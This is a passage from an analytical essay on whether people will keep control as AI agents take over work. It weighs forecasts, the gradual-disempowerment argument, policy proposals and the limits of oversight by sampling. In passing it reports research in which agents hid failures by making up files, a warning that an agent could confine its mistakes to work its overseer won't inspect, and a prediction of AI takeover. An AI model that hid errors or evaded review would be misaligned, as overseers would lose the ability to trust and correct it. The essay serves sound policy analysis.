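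This evidence better supports the view that people will keep their jobs for some time than the view that they will keep control. Narayanan points out that the number of radiologists has grown and the number of translators has held steady, despite predictions that AI would replace them. But a translator can stay employed while approving text that nobody has read closely. Some changes also require no reorganisation by employers. Many programmers stopped approving each of their agent's actions when Anthropic changed a default setting in August 2026.

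Narayanan compares the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. But a crane operator can see the load, while an agent's supervisor often sees only the agent's report of what it did. Narayanan does warn researchers against using agents as black boxes, because he thinks they would gradually give up control. He also says that the future he hopes for is not guaranteed and will need policy, so he is partly calling for that future as well as predicting it.

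*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, says they are probably closer to right than wrong that the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035. But it argues that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has, which would make "normal" the wrong word.

### From single decisions to goals and limits

Many developers expect people to stay in the loop but their role to change, with people setting goals and limits and software making individual decisions. In May 2025 Lamanna expected each worker to manage a team of agents. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that being able to intervene matters more than approving every action. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, predicts that most future tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it, so this view is compatible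 with slow adoption.

The reasoning starts from the shortage of human attention. Suppose a worker manages ten agents that each take 200 actions a day. Even if the worker spent a whole eight-hour day reviewing them, each action would get only about 14 seconds, so it seems sensible for people to spend their time on the goals instead.

Labour economists give this view less support than one might expect. Autor (2024), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hoped that AI would let more workers with some basic training make high-stakes decisions that only elite experts now make. That would put more people in the loop for individual decisions. However, he wrote that AI can do this and did not say that employers would choose it.

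Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, show that the same kind of automation can affect two jobs differently. As computers took over routine tasks, accounting clerks' work became more specialised, and their wages rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' work became easier to enter, and their wages fell by 13% while their numbers rose by 175%. The supervision of agents could follow either pattern. Supervisors will be few and well paid if they are left with the difficult choices about what to pursue and what to forbid. If they are left with a queue of requests to approve, employers can hire almost anyone, including people who couldn't recognise a mistake.

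The developers' argument assumes that people who set limits also control the results, which is doubtful. A limit works if the person who writes it can foresee what might go wrong, and in Yan's experiment, people who wrote rules in advance blocked fewer excessive actions than people who decided case by case. Managers of human teams have the same difficulty, but their staff usually understand the purpose of a rule and will often ask about a case it doesn't cover.

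### The competition argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect people to drop out of the loop even without an AI rebellion or a sudden jump in AI ability. They start by claiming that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on human participation. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People can therefore influence the economy through ordinary earning and spending, as well as through strikes and boycotts.

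If AI does the work instead, people lose both kinds of influence. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens whose labour it no longer taxes. At first, people may still live well on investments or state payments while their share of economic decisions shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

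The argument is that competition would push companies to allow this. Firms that keep strict human oversight would be slower and more expensive than firms that hand decisions to AI, so they would either give it up or lose their customers. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI workers can be copied cheaply, that labour law and payroll taxes apply only to human workers, and that firms and individuals will stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. They also doubt that anyone could closely oversee AI labour on such a scale. In a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and jobs, Tawil finds that people alarmed about layoffs have a similar worry about competition from "AI-first" businesses, and places Narayanan, Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu in a more patient group.

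A simple example shows what the competition argument depends on. Two insurers each charge £100 for a policy and spend £96 on it, including £2 to have people review claims decisions. One insurer then stops the reviews and cuts its price to £98.

| | Cost per policy | Profit at £98 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the reviews | £96 | £2 |
| Drops them, and errors cost it nothing | £94 | £4 |
| Drops them, and errors cost it £3 | £97 | £1 |

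If errors cost the insurer nothing, the rival that keeps its reviewers loses half its profit by matching the new price. If errors cost the insurer £3 a policy, the reviewers save at least as much as they cost, and competition favours keeping them. As with chatbot replies, only the errors that the company pays for affect its profit, so competition tends to remove people from decisions when somebody else bears the consequences of errors.

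A law could stop this by making every insurer review its decisions, since none could then save money by dropping review. This is the most obvious gap in the argument. Kulveit and colleagues try to close it by arguing that companies that profit from replacing people will use the money to influence public opinion and policy, which would weaken such laws. That may happen, but it is a prediction about politics and doesn't follow from competition alone. Companies have long lobbied against safety rules and have often lost. A stronger reason to doubt that a national law would work is that it doesn't bind foreign competitors.

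*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios also assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is questionable because companies that build AI need chip factories, power stations and customers, which a society with failing institutions might not be able to maintain. A collapse that stopped AI progress would not be reassuring, but it would differ from the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

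### The November 2026 forecasts

On 10 November 2026, the day Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published their essay, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published a nearly opposite conclusion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

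Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and used several methods to estimate when AI could replace human researchers.

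| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The project's own model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-times speed-up | February 2027 |
| A straight-line extrapolation of how well AI chooses research directions | July or September 2027 |
| An extrapolation of how much of Anthropic's research work is automated | Late 2027 |
| An extrapolation of how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

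The close agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because at least two of the methods use evidence about a single company. The group's forecasts have also changed considerably. Its April 2025 scenario had AI automating coding in 2027. By the end of 2025, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected this around 2030, and the group's model put superintelligence in 2034. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed. Even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that METR's report implied for November. They were right to revise their forecast after such a surprise, and they acknowledge that the model was wrong, but another surprise could move the dates just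 as far.

Other close observers of the field have also moved their forecasts earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

Even if the dates are right, it doesn't follow that people will leave the loop. Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI. A real company can have both, and might keep people to choose the goals or look for signs of deception even if they didn't speed up the research. But the forecast implies that people would no longer be needed to make progress. By the competition argument, the handful of companies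 in the race would then be tempted to remove whoever slowed them down.

The forecast also assumes that AI development doesn't slow down. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make such a system safe, so they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments agreed to a slowdown and 2027 passed without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast wouldn't have been wrong.

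### Keeping people by rule

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues argued that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control to an agent, and concluded that developers should not build agents that work without any human control. In 2026, Mitchell and colleagues added that developers cannot list and test every sequence of actions before release, because agents are designed to find their own way through a task. Somebody therefore has to judge what the agent does while it is running.

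This argument is hard to reconcile with Mitchell and colleagues' other main conclusion, that overseeing agents wears down the abilities oversight requires. They also cite research in which agents hid their failures, for example by making up files, and warn that an agent could confine its mistakes to work it predicts its overseer won't inspect. If so, a rule that only requires a person to be present would be weakest when people most needed protection. Mitchell and colleagues accept this, so they also propose safeguards such as planted errors.

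Burnham's demand is broader. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the principle that humans must always retain control comes with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
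- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

The first guardrail describes a person on the loop. An agent that pays refunds by itself could satisfy it if someone could detect a fault and stop the agent. Burnham's main concern was AI development. He warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction, and Associated Press (2026) reported that he wanted human control "at every level" of AI development.

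He based the warning on a letter of 29 November from the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*, they believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They wrote more firmly that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

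ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the Institute had found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. If a system can complete a one-hour task today, then in a year it could complete one of nearly three hours at the eight-month rate, or more than five hours at a five-month rate. The figures cover only cyber tasks, and a longer task isn't necessarily harder to oversee, so they support the worry only indirectly.

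The Institute's uncertainty isn't a reason to reject Burnham's demand. People insure houses that will probably never burn down, and losing control of AI might be impossible to reverse. But a rule can't supply a method of control that nobody has found yet. If current techniques turn out to be inadequate, a developer could comply only by not building or not releasing the system, and Downing Street didn't say in its statement whether developers would have to do that. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had raised this problem 12 days earlier in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists a power to stop among ten gaps in the regulation of AI.

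Burnham hopes to secure a "Manchester Compact" at a G20 summit in November 2027, though he acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until then to act. If the AI Futures Project is right, a superhuman AI researcher may exist before the leaders meet. The United States would also have to agree, and in September President Trump dismissed the need for international guardrails, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. An agreement that didn't include American companies would do little to reduce the competitive pressure.

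### When the person makes things worse

Some people think a human should leave the loop wherever human involvement does more harm than good. Kapoor and colleagues criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as protecting the status quo for its own sake. Ben Green argues against oversight policies partly out of the same concern, and Anthropic acted on a similar view when it made automated checks the default.

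People check decisions to get better results, but experiments show that their checks sometimes make results worse. Where that happens, insisting on a human check means accepting more crashes or more missed tumours to preserve a procedure. Anyone who demands human control in those cases has to explain why the procedure is worth the added harm.

Accuracy may not be the only reason for a human check, and Narayanan's positions suggest which tasks need one for other reasons. He co-wrote the criticism of resistance to self-driving cars, but in his keynote he called automating peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers, a trap that would give AI control over the direction of research. These positions are consistent because passengers and other road users broadly agree on what a good journey is, so crashes can be counted and compared. Peer reviewers help to decide what counts as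 good research, so there is no agreed score to show that a machine does it better.

If the software or the cases change after human review has been removed, the finding that review lowered accuracy may no longer hold, and nobody will be left to test it again. An employer could have people decide a random 2% of cases without seeing the AI's answer, to find out whether they have become useful again and to keep a few of them in practice. But the less accurate decision-maker would then be handling those cases, which would be hard to justify in medicine unless the software still made the final decision.

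### Where they really disagree

The AI Futures Project and Narayanan disagree about the speed of adoption partly because they are forecasting different things. The AI Futures Project forecasts what AI will be able to do, mainly inside the companies that build it. Those companies can use a new model as soon as it works, without having to persuade a hospital board or planning authority. Narayanan forecasts when the rest of the economy will change. Both forecasts would be right if AI could do all white-collar work in 2028 but offices still hadn't handed that work over.

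Narayanan and people who expect superintelligence disagree about whether it could overcome the obstacles to adoption. Narayanan argues that many of them lie outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials that take 10 to 15 years, and that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Someone who expects superintelligence could reply that it would find ways around many of these obstacles, for instance by redesigning an office's work in a week. Existing evidence can't settle this, because nobody has observed an organisation with such a system. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the answer, because it applies even if adoption takes decades.

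Narayanan counts being accountable for the finished product among the parts of a job that AI isn't shrinking. But Air Canada was held liable for a chatbot reply that no employee had reviewed. Liability requires a party that can pay, and a company can pay even if nobody understood the decision.

Whether companies keep humans in the loop depends partly on the form of liability. If a company must pay for every harmful error, however careful it was, it will look for the cheapest way to prevent errors, which may be another program. If it pays only when it failed to take reasonable care, having a person sign off may help prove that it took care, even if that person catches no errors. The second rule would keep more people in the loop, some of them in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where they are blamed for failures they had little control over. The Commons committee lists liability and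 redress among the gaps it identifies, so the choice between these rules is still partly open, at least in Britain.

The deepest disagreement is over whether people can control the whole without reviewing each part. Developers who expect people to set goals and limits must believe this is possible, as must anyone who would be satisfied by Burnham's first guardrail. Sampling offers some support for this belief. Suppose a shop's agent pays a million refunds a year and a supervisor carefully checks 300 of them at random. If 2% of all refunds are wrong, the sample will contain about six errors, with only a 0.2% chance of containing none. The supervisor can therefore control the general standard of the work while checking only 0.03% of the refunds.

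Checking a sample of refunds will almost certainly miss rare but serious errors. If one refund in 100,000 exposes a customer's bank details, there will be about ten such cases a year, and the sample has only a 0.3% chance of including any of them. To prevent them, the shop needs either limits that make them impossible or a check on every refund, which in practice has to be automated.

Kulveit and colleagues have a more fundamental objection, which better sampling wouldn't resolve. Every company might control its own agents perfectly and still contribute to a change that nobody chose. If each employer replaces its staff for good reasons of its own, people's share of income falls across the economy, and so does their influence as workers and customers. No supervisor would see an error, because each agent would be doing what its owner wanted. People would have to exercise control through taxes,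 ownership or votes instead, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would be losing power there too.
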